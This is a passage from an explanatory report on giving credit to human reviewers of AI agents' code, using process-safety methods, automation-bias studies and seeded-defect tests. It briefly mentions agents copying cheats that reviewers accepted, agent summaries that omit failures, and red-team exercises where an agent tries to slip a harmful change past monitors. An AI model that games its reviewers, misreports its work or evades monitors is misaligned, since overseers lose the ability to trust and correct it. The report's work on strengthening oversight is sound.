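Whaley and Kelly object to applying the levels automatically. They argue that two large tasks are dependent only if the same mistaken understanding affects both, and that analysts should have to give a reason for assuming it does. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, moved in a similar direction with a model published in 2021, which has analysts work out how the first failure changes the context of later actions. For AI review, each of the four links is a reason to assume dependence. A company that finds none of them in a particular scenario can fairly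 assume little or no dependence.

A company must also apply the formula only to a miss rate measured under independent conditions, such as reviews of human-written code without any AI commentary. If it measured its reviewers on defective AI output, with the AI's summary in front of them as usual, the miss rate already includes the summary's influence, and the formula would count it twice.

### Ways to make the reviewer more independent

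**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** Siddique compares several ways for engineers to work with an AI. In the weakest, the engineer starts from the AI's analysis. In a stronger one, people and the AI analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst combines the results. In another, the engineer works alone first and then asks the AI what is missing. Siddique argues that this removes most of the AI's influence, but that engineers may still drop their own findings when the AI disagrees. These conclusions come from a mathematical model with assumed values, so they don't establish how much a real team would gain.

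The experimental evidence is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's opinion before giving their own, to see it afterwards, or to use conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those without the AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. But the AI alone scored 90%, so the trial mostly tested good advice, and following good advice early does no harm. The trial doesn't settle whether judging first protects people when the advice is wrong. The pathologists judged first and still abandoned some correct estimates after seeing wrong advice.

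Judging first also leaves a record. A company can use it to count how often reviewers changed a correct judgement to match the AI's, and so estimate the dependence instead of guessing it.

Reviewers can't write every code change themselves before they look at the agent's version, but they can first read the request and write down what the change must and must not do, for example "only support staff can open customer records". If this takes two minutes per change, doing it for all 4,800 changes takes 160 of the reviewers' 440 hours and leaves 3.5 minutes to read each one. It makes more sense to do this only for the riskiest changes.

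**Evidence from a separate source** is probably the most valuable remedy, because it can reveal an error in the AI's account, just as a second gauge can reveal that the first is stuck. Whaley and Kelly consider the quality of new information the best way to break dependence between human actions. They describe an analysis of a nuclear plant that was losing cooling water during a shutdown. Operators might disbelieve the falling level at first, but once it fell far enough, the pumps would fail audibly and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judged this so hard to explain away that they assumed zero dependence between the failure to notice the leak and the later response.

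For the missing permission check, the equivalent would be to log in to a test copy of the service with an unauthorised account and try to open a customer record. If the record opens, the permission checks don't work, even if the agent says it added them. The company can also have people write some tests that the agent can't alter, and record the agent's commands in a log that the agent doesn't write. The log could show that the agent failed to find a file, even if the agent's summary leaves this out.

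The company should trace each piece of evidence back to its origin, much as HSE told plants to compare their equipment with the drawings. A dashboard, a test report and a written summary may look like three sources when the agent produced the contents of all three. If the reviewer's separate evidence is another AI system's opinion, the company should expect the two systems to make some of the same errors. An ordinary program that searches for routes to customer records that skip a permission check checks for less, but it is much less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

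Separate evidence also has to work. The switch at Buncefield was separate but failed. If the test copy of the service gives every account full access, the reviewer will see a false problem every time and soon stop looking. If it blocks every account, it will never reveal a missing check.

**Using a different person from the requester** removes the most direct link between the reviewer and the cause, and LOPA requires it whenever the request could be the cause. However, the second person may not know what the requester wanted, and may miss some defects as a result. Suppose that independent reviewers miss 10% of the defects that come from faulty requests and 15% of the others. Of the 2.4 defects a year, about 0.33 then get through, compared with 0.78 when requesters review their own agents' work. The miss rate is still 14%, which is too high for a tenfold credit. If the requester also reads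 the change, the company may catch more of the agent's departures from the request, but it shouldn't multiply the two people's miss rates without evidence.

Two people aren't necessarily independent of each other either. McLeod warns that a second person's check may be less effective than companies assume, and that a bonus scheme or a manager's emphasis on production can weaken several people's checks at once. Whaley and Kelly add that even a different crew may not be independent, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. They consider dependence likely when the checker stands beside the operator, the two know and trust each other, and the checker doesn't use a form.

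A second reviewer who reads the same summary is as likely to be misled by its omissions as the first. The remedy therefore has to fit what links the reviewer to the cause. A company needs a new reviewer if the request was faulty, and separate evidence if the summary is misleading. If everyone in the company mistakenly believes that all staff may see customer records, neither remedy will help until someone compares the change with the policy itself.

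## Checking training, instructions and power to act

A reviewer who is independent of the cause still has to recognise the defect, know how to respond, and have the power to act. Plants check this separately for each alarm and don't give credit for an operator's general competence alone.

### What a plant has to have in place

Bridges and colleagues require a troubleshooting guide for every alarm response that a plant credits. The guide is a procedure for correcting the problem before it becomes an emergency. It covers the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to fix or bypass the problem. Much of the content can come from the plant's existing hazard study. If the study lists an open bypass valve as a possible cause, the guide includes a step for making sure the valve is tightly closed. Ideally, the operator can open the guide from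 the control screen with one click.

The plant then has to train everyone who might need to respond, on every shift, including those who stand in during illness, training and holidays. Operators also have to practise the response. In the storage-sphere example, the second alarm becomes a valid layer only when a guide describes the response and each operator practises it once a year. Practice can also reveal that a valve is locked or its wrench is missing. Finally, the operator needs feedback that the action worked, such as a level that stops rising. HSE similarly expects automatic protection systems to indicate that they have carried out the necessary action.

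Bridges and colleagues give a formula for estimating how much these conditions matter. They start from an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiply it by penalties for poor conditions and by a practice factor. For an operator who practises n times a year, counting real alarms as well as drills, the practice factor is

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

One practice a year gives a factor of about 27 and an error probability of 0.022. A result above 0.1 earns no credit.

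| Conditions | Estimated PFD | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One practice a year, all else normal | 0.02 | Tenfold |
| One practice in five years, all else normal | 0.06 | Tenfold |
| One practice a year, instructions omit the task | 0.18 | None |
| One practice a year, poor or no training | 0.22 | None |
| One practice a year, no instructions at hand | 0.44 | None |

The other conditions are very rarely all normal. Slight fatigue, which Bridges and colleagues consider usual in the industry, doubles the estimate, and that alone would disqualify the operator who practises once in five years. The penalties come partly from a nuclear method and partly from the consultancy's own data, so they shouldn't be used to calculate a reviewer's miss rate. But they suggest that missing instructions can do more harm than infrequent practice.

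### What a reviewer's instructions would contain

Without instructions, reviewers may not agree on what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most initially set out to grade all the tests themselves and compare their grades with the AI's. The reviewers in the running example don't have time to redo all the AI's work in this way.

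The troubleshooting guide is a good model for written instructions. The table applies it to the petrol tank and to a missing permission check.

| Part of the guide | High-level alarm on the tank | Possible missing permission check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate action | Stop the delivery | Block the change |
| Is it real? | Compare the level with a separate gauge | Try to open a customer record from an unauthorised account on a test copy |
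| Find and fix the cause | Check the planned volume and the valves | Correct the route that skips the check, and look for the same error in the agent's other changes |
| Bypass | Send the remaining petrol to another tank | Keep the old version running |

No alarm prompts the reviewer at a hold point, so the instructions also have to specify what to look for. For this type of defect, the reviewer could be required to reject the change if anyone outside the support team can open a customer record. The instructions would also require test results for every route the change affects. If a result is missing or the reviewer can't interpret it, the default is to reject the change.

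**Defect types.** If a company compiles its list from the tasks on which its AI system often fails, the list could leave out most errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for types of school maths problem that language models got wrong at least a third of the time. Five types met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one type met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%. Both models are old, and maths problems are not code, but these shares are far below the 90% of serious defects that a list must cover for a tenfold credit. A company would do better to start from the consequences it can't accept, such as exposed customer records, because reviewers can check for those however rarely the agent causes them.

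Reviewers need evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. A reference that appears to support the output may not be enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors first answered medical questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with its sources. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought the sources did not support the model, but only 35% if they thought a source did. Some of this difference may arise because plausible errors are easier to find sources for. Supporting sources also made doctors more likely to adopt correct advice (77% compared with 34%), but requiring a citation for every AI answer could make reviewers worse at rejecting wrong answers.

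A company can write such instructions only for AI output whose defects it can describe well enough for different reviewers to reach the same verdict. This is often possible for code, invoices or dose calculations. In a market analysis, a reviewer can check that the sources exist and the figures add up, but no checklist can establish that the analysis is sound. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a computer-using agent. It found that the participants' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked.

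Writing the criteria down may not be enough either. When a new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. So a company still has to show that its instructions help reviewers catch more defects.

### Does training reduce automation bias?

Automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, that training taught doctors what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. Doctors offered flawed advice in half of their cases put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors offered only sound advice. If the two groups did equally well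 on cases with sound advice, the first group was right in only about 62% of cases with flawed advice.

But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) does include a comparison, but it tested a warning rather than a course. Participants decided whether samples contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample. The table shows the error rates for that kind.

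| Group | While the AI gave advice | After the AI was gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, with a warning about errors | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely reduced errors while people had the wrong advice in front of them, which is the situation a reviewer is in. It seems to have done more to stop them from repeating the AI's mistake later.

Training can also change how people use the AI. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat errors from the users' own rankings, which made both its advice and their final answers worse. Training in how to prompt the assistant reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. Training could usefully teach reviewers to leave their own verdict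 out of the prompt when they ask an AI system for a second opinion.

To learn from experience with a bad adviser, people need to find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. The questions were deliberately hard, so participants often couldn't judge the advice for themselves.

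Reviewers usually get feedback late or not at all, since a defect they approved may stay hidden for months. A company should at least tell the reviewer when it finds one. But serious defects are so rare that feedback from ordinary work will mostly confirm that approving was right, and reviewers will get less practice at catching them than the yearly exercise in the storage-sphere example provides. Training therefore needs practice cases in which the AI is wrong more often than usual, and reviewers should get the correct answer soon after each case.

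Teaching people where an AI system fails has had mixed results. Stringham and colleagues note that an earlier attempt did not make people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help. In their own user study, such teaching did help people predict when the model would fail. That could be useful to a reviewer who can't solve a problem but can pass it to someone who can.

None of these experiments randomly assigned professional reviewers to training or no training and then counted the defects they caught. A company can reasonably expect training to help somewhat, but a completed course is not evidence for a tenfold credit.

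### Does skill fade with AI use?

Reviewers may also lose skills after the company trains them, especially if the AI does work that they used to do. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, reports that the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterwards. This rate is the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

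The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time.

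A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
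| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. However, the trial had no separate control group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group's results are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points from baseline. The two studies have conflicting results but share an author, Yuichi Mori, so they don't come from rival research teams.

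Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unproven risk, and neither study concerned people who review AI-written code. The precautions are fairly easy to take. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A software company could have its reviewers write some code themselves and review some changes without the agent's summary.

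### Power to reject and to stop

Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand when they should and have the control to do so. Otherwise, an organisation can make them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that overseers who are poorly placed to act may end up approving everything and taking the blame for outcomes they could not influence. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors commonly call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the AI.

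If managers can overrule a rejection, their decisions are part of the protection layer. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of serious defects, but managers trying to meet a deadline release one in ten of the changes that reviewers rightly rejected. The layer then stops only 95% × 90% = 85.5% of serious defects. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.15, which is above the 0.1 limit for a tenfold credit, even though the reviewers miss only 5%. Requiring new evidence before anyone can reverse a rejection would help.

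People correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Rejecting changes by default when unsure can take up much of a reviewer's time. If reviewers in the running example are unsure about one change in ten, they reject 480 changes a year for this reason alone. If explaining each rejection and checking the new version takes 15 minutes, this uses 120 of their 440 hours and cuts the time for each ordinary review from 5.5 minutes to 4. Reviewers who also have to meet a quota have a strong incentive to convince themselves that they are sure. The company can reduce these pressures by making the agent or the requester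 supply the missing evidence, and by leaving rejected changes out of any target for speed.

The decision also has to take effect. At a hold point, the company should check that nobody, including the agent, can merge a rejected change through another route, such as an administrator's account. Under live supervision, stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. For example, if the agent has told another computer to delete files, that computer may continue deleting them. The supervisor needs confirmation from the affected system that the deletion has stopped, because a message from the agent shows only that it received the command.

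### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 covers what developers must make possible, and Article 26 covers the duties of organisations that use the systems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, sets out these duties, and the table compares them with the LOPA conditions.

| LOPA condition | Articles 14 and 26 |
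| --- | --- |
| Clear signal | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, but it need not mark individual defects |
| Enough time | No minimum. Overseers must have "necessary support", which might include time |
| Independence from the cause | No general rule. For remote biometric identification, two people must verify each match |
| Instructions | Users must follow the developer's instructions, which describe the oversight measures. No duty to write a response for each type of failure |
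| Training | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training, and be aware of automation bias |
| Power to act | Overseers must have authority and be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or interrupt the system |
| Tested response | No required catch rate or test of the overseers |

The Act's articles match LOPA most closely on the power to act. A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to human intervention. The articles do not expressly require enough time for review, general independence or measured performance. Even under the rule on biometric identification, the two people are not independent in the LOPA sense if both rely on the same misleading image.

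*In Principle* also identifies a gap in the duties of organisations that use AI. Article 26 specifies who should carry out oversight, but no provision expressly requires these organisations to apply it. The paper concludes that they must, because they have to follow the developer's instructions and because oversight is one of the Act's central aims.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent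 that writes a company's ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

Organisations that develop or use AI already have a separate duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Given the results of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, compliance is weak evidence that reviewers will reject wrong output.

The postponement gives the EU's standards bodies time to write more detailed rules. Companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standards could fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring tests of overseers. As the articles stand, a company could comply by appointing a trained reviewer with full authority to reject output, even if nobody has measured how many defects that reviewer misses and the reviewer would therefore earn no credit in a LOPA.

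## Testing whether the response works

Process engineers use "validation" to mean gathering evidence that a protection layer achieves the PFD used in the analysis. Much of the practical guidance on validating an operator's response comes from Bridges and colleagues, who are consultants in the field and so have an interest in human responses being credited. But they also insist on tests that few chemical plants carry out. A draft of CCPS's 2015 book contained much of their material, but the published version omits it.

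According to Chastain and Bridges in *When Are Human IPLs Valid*, Eastman Chemical stopped using human responses as protection layers and resumed once it had a validation programme.

### Four ways to validate a response

Bridges and colleagues rank four methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the plant does | When it is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert judgement | Experienced staff assess the response and its conditions | For a PFD of 0.1, if the response passes a short screen |
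| Generic data | Engineers compare the figure with industry data and watch for updates | When the plant has no results of its own |
| Prediction | An analyst calculates the PFD from the task and its conditions | When the response fails the screen |
| Site data | The plant counts successes and failures in its own drills or real events | In any case, if there are enough results |

A plant can use one method to set a figure and another to check it. Suppose engineers assume that a level sensor fails once every ten years, and the manufacturer later calculates one failure every six years. That calculation may invalidate the engineers' analysis. Industry data, though, would not normally override a plant's own results.

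The screen for expert judgement checks for the four warning signs described earlier, such as less than 15 minutes to respond or no explicit instructions. If none applies, the response is credited with 0.1 even if no one has watched an operator perform it, which seems lenient.

Human review will often fail even this screen. The reviewers in the running example have 5.5 minutes per change, and many companies give reviewers no explicit criteria for rejecting a change. Generic data don't help much either, because the usual failure probability of 0.1 is for people responding to alarms, and published miss rates for AI output come from other people doing other tasks. The remaining sources of evidence are prediction and data from the site itself.

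### What 98 successful drills prove

Bridges and colleagues' main site data come from the 98 drills mentioned earlier, at companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) had already reported these drills, so they are not recent. Supervisors or engineers picked operators at random and usually gave them little warning. They drilled each of the 12 responses 5 to 12 times, and nobody failed.

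A record without failures doesn't mean that the PFD is zero. If each drill fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the PFD | Bound after doubling for stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 12 | 22% | 44% |
| 29 | 10% | 20% |
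| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 98 | 3% | 6% |

The last column allows for the stress of a real event, which a drill can't fully reproduce. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate for this reason. Doubling has no effect when the observed rate is zero, unless the analyst applies it to the upper bound. With the upper bound doubled, a plant needs 59 error-free drills to support a PFD of 0.1, compared with 29 without the adjustment.

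None of the 12 responses has been drilled enough to support a failure probability of 0.1 by itself. The 98 drills together do support it, if the responses are similar enough to pool. Staff at the three sites thought they were, because the results were the same for every operator and alarm. However, when nobody fails, the results will be the same even if some responses are harder than others.

Pooling also can't show whether operators would have noticed the alarm, because a card told each of them about it. Staff at the sites suggested using simulators to include detection and diagnosis. They also wanted more stress and surprise, citing the film *Crimson Tide*, in which a submarine captain starts a missile drill at the end of a minor crisis.

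Drilling every operator on every response takes a lot of time. Bridges and Clark give the example of a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, which makes 2,600 combinations. At ten minutes each, the drills would take about 430 hours a year. The plant could instead test a random sample of 131 combinations, which takes about an hour per operator. If eight or more drills fail, the whole group of responses loses its credit. The threshold drops to four to allow for stress.

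The first limit is sound because the group would pass only about 4% of the time if the true PFD in drills were 0.1. The second limit is a little loose. If operators failed 5% of drills, and therefore 10% of real events, the group would still pass about 10% of the time. A limit of three failures would reduce this to about 4%.

### Predicting the failure rate from the conditions

The prediction method is the formula given earlier, which multiplies a baseline error probability of 0.0008 by a practice factor and by a penalty for each poor condition. The table applies it to an operator who practises once a year, adding one poor condition at a time.

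| Condition added | Multiplier | Predicted PFD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One practice a year | 27.5 | 0.022 |
| Slight fatigue | 2 | 0.044 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.088 |
| Some unclear labels or displays | 2 | 0.176 |

The response still qualifies for a PFD of 0.1 if the operator is slightly tired and under high stress, but it loses the credit altogether if a few labels are unclear. The result can depend on whether an analyst rates the displays as "good" or as having "some unclear labels". Bridges and colleagues estimate that a trained specialist needs about 15 minutes to analyze each response. A drill takes about as long, and they conclude that it is probably the better choice.

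For human review, it isn't clear what counts as practice. Each reviewer in the running example reads 1,200 changes a year but encounters a serious defect only about 0.6 times. The formula gives a PFD of about 0.0008 if every review counts, but 0.03, nearly 40 times as much, if only reviews of changes with serious defects count. Counting only those reviews is closer to the method, which counts drills and real responses to the same alarm.

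The formula also behaves strangely for very frequent tasks, because the practice factor eventually starts to rise with repetition. Somebody who approves 80 items on each of 250 working days performs 20,000 repetitions a year. The practice factor is then about 160, and the predicted PFD is 0.128 before any penalty. This isn't good evidence that people who approve things all day stop checking, because Bridges and colleagues don't extend the formula this far and the older version, in Bridges and Clark, has no rising term. The older version starts from 0.01 and multiplies by (12/n)^0.25, where n is the number of repetitions a year. At one repetition a year, it gives 0.019 and the newer version gives 0.022. At 20,000, the older version gives its lowest permitted value, 0.01.

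A company that wants credit for its reviewers needs site data, but waiting for real defects takes too long. At 2.4 serious defects a year, the reviewers in the example would face 29 in about 12 years and 59 in about 25. The company would also overestimate the reviewers' performance, because it knows about every defect they catch but only about the misses that later come to light.

Records of real defects are still worth keeping as a check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share of AI-written outputs that turn out to have defects, by how much oversight each output received. A company will usually give its riskiest changes the most oversight, so those changes may have more defects than the rest even if the oversight works well.

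### How airports test their screeners

Airports have the same problem, because real bombs are too rare to show whether a screener would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. This is a seeded error, a known defect placed among real items to test whether reviewers catch it. The system records whether the screener caught the added weapon and immediately shows them the result. After catching one, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real weapon.

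Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million added images. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew the airport monitored them this way, but not which bags had an added image.

Buser and colleagues compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who did better on the added images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect some real skill at detection. But the screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the added images. The 79% can't be taken as the rate for terrorists, because the airport decided how hard to make each covert test, and the screeners did much worse on the hardest ones.

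It took about 100 added images per screener to tell better screeners from worse ones with modest reliability. By the last half-year the number had risen to 189, because most screeners scored so highly that they differed little. They may have improved, or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, so most could have stayed in use for years.

Some seeded errors also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners rated 34% of a sample of images as showing a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation. The same researchers measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), in which 83 professional screeners examined 600 such images, with and without the weapon. The flaw that made weapons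 easier to find was poor alignment, which appeared in about one image in six. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all parallel.

Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the added weapons. Without the alignment flaw, the detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower. When the researchers excluded images of simple, uncluttered bags, the rate fell by about ten points, so the miss rate rose from 12% to about 22%. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. A company that seeds errors should therefore worry more about whether its test cases are too easy than about small giveaways.

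### Planting defects in a review queue

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, in which a dangerous command replaced a real one, was a seeded-error test. A company can test its code reviewers in much the same way. For the missing permission check, the procedure could be:

1. A coordinator outside the review team takes a sound change that the agent wrote, keeps a copy, and removes one permission check from the original.
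2. The coordinator runs the automated tests. If they catch the defect, the coordinator discards the seed, because a defect like that would not normally reach a reviewer.
3. The agent's summary stays as it was, including the statement that the change checks permissions.
4. The change enters the ordinary queue under the agent's name, at a normal time of day. A separate control prevents anyone from merging it, whatever the reviewer decides.
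5. Once the reviewer has decided, the system reveals the seed and explains the defect. The sound copy then goes to another reviewer in the usual way.

The ordinary queue tests whether reviewers notice a defect that nobody has told them about, which the drill with the card did not. The misleading summary matters because reviewers will see one when the agent makes a real mistake. A miss rate measured this way needs no further allowance for dependence.

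Reviewers should know that the company seeds errors, just as airport screeners know they are tested, but nothing should mark a change as seeded. A new file date or an unfamiliar author could reveal it. Agents shouldn't have access to the seeded errors. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that they had seen a reviewer accept, so they might copy a seeded error in the same way.

The coordinator should first try the merge control on a harmless change, since a mistake in the control could put a real vulnerability into the live service. Because of the control, the test shows whether the reviewer rejects the change, but not whether a rejection keeps it out of the service. The company can test that separately with a harmless change.

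**Choosing the defects.** Realistic seeds are easiest to make from the agent's own past mistakes, especially those that reviewers missed the first time. The set needs to cover every kind of defect for which the company wants credit and should include defects buried in long, complicated changes. Catching 59 missing permission checks would not show that reviewers can catch faulty payment calculations. The company should retire seeds that everybody catches or that reviewers might remember. Buser and colleagues similarly advise airports to replace more of their easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

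**Scoring.** A reviewer who rejects every change will catch every planted defect, so the company also has to measure how often reviewers reject sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on 65 defects planted in copies of a scientific software toolkit, along with 69 sound controls. The design would also suit human reviewers. Together with an automatic check, the AI reviewer stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. The researchers also checked whether the stated reason for each rejection named the planted defect. A company should do the same, because a reviewer can reject a defective change for its untidy layout without noticing that it lacks a permission check.

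**Number of seeds.** Reviewers will probably miss some seeds, and each miss raises the number the company needs. The table gives the smallest test that supports a PFD of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Seeds missed | Seeds needed | Seeds needed if real defects are missed twice as often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

The last column is the safer choice. Reviewers see the seeds during ordinary work, so the stress of a real event matters less for them than for operators. But the airport results suggest that easy test cases can hide nearly half of the misses, so the test needs a margin of about that size. The company should also set the number of seeds in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer applies.

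In the running example, 59 seeds a year would make up about 1.2% of the queue, towards the low end of the 1–4% that airports use. At 5.5 minutes each, reviewing them would take between five and six of the reviewers' 440 hours. Preparing them would probably take much longer. Each of the four reviewers would see only about 15 seeds, so the result would apply to the team as a whole. For comparing screeners, Buser and colleagues recommend showing each one 100 seeds. Doing that here would add 400 seeds to the queue, or one for every 12 real changes.

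Seeding also lowers the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. With 59 seeds, about one change in 80 has a serious defect, instead of one in 2,000. Airports use threat image projection partly for this benefit, since it raises the number of threats that screeners see. For a company, however, it means that the measured miss rate holds only while the seeding continues. If the company runs one test, records a PFD of 0.1 and then stops seeding, that figure no longer applies, because serious defects are rare again.

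*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) compares neutral conditions with an explicit audit, using a verified reference and one known alteration. A company could similarly plant a defect in a change, put the change in some reviewers' ordinary queue, and ask other reviewers to look for a defect in it. If 95% find the defect when asked but only 60% find it in the queue, the reviewers have the skill but don't use it in their daily work. More time or fewer changes to review would then probably help more than additional training.

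Seeds can also test the reviewers and an AI monitor together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of deliberately seeded flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. This avoids having to assume that the two fail independently. Suppose that, out of 200 seeds, the monitor misses 34 and the reviewers miss 40. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 7 of the same seeds. If both miss the same 24, the combined miss rate is 12%, more than three times the 3.4% obtained by multiplying their separate miss rates.

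*Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" as an option for testing whether reviewers stand by their decisions. The organisation provides deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. A seeded-defect test doesn't check this, because it ends with the reviewer's first decision. In the running example, the coordinator could reply to a correct rejection with a plausible but false explanation from the agent, such as "another service already checks permissions", and see whether the reviewer gives way.

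Airports still use covert tests alongside the added images, partly because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no added weapon. Covert tests also cover other checks, such as searching bags by hand. The nearest equivalent for AI is an exercise in which an agent is told to get a harmful change through the whole process, including the tests, monitors and reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes such experiments and points out that they have to run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which makes them less realistic. Seeds in the real queue are more realistic but test less of the process.

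### When a test result stops being valid

Plants both validate the response and audit that validation. Auditors check that the plant ran the tests as planned and that the procedures, training and data support the credit, but they don't retest the operators. According to Bridges and colleagues, the first audit typically takes place after one year and later ones every five years. The tests are more frequent, with each operator practising each response about once a year unless the plant uses a sample.

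Five years is far too long to go without retesting human review of AI output, because the company may replace the model several times in that time. How often to retest is an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and intervene. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not carry over to other settings. The paper mentions AI updates and changes of personnel as possible reasons to repeat an experiment, but doesn't settle on an interval.

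A sensible rule is to retest after certain changes as well as on a schedule. At least four kinds of change should void a test result until the company retests.

When the company upgrades the agent to a new model, the agent may make different mistakes and describe them more persuasively. The old seeded errors would then test reviewers on mistakes the agent no longer makes. The company needs new seeded errors based on the new model's mistakes, and it can start collecting those mistakes in a trial before the upgrade.

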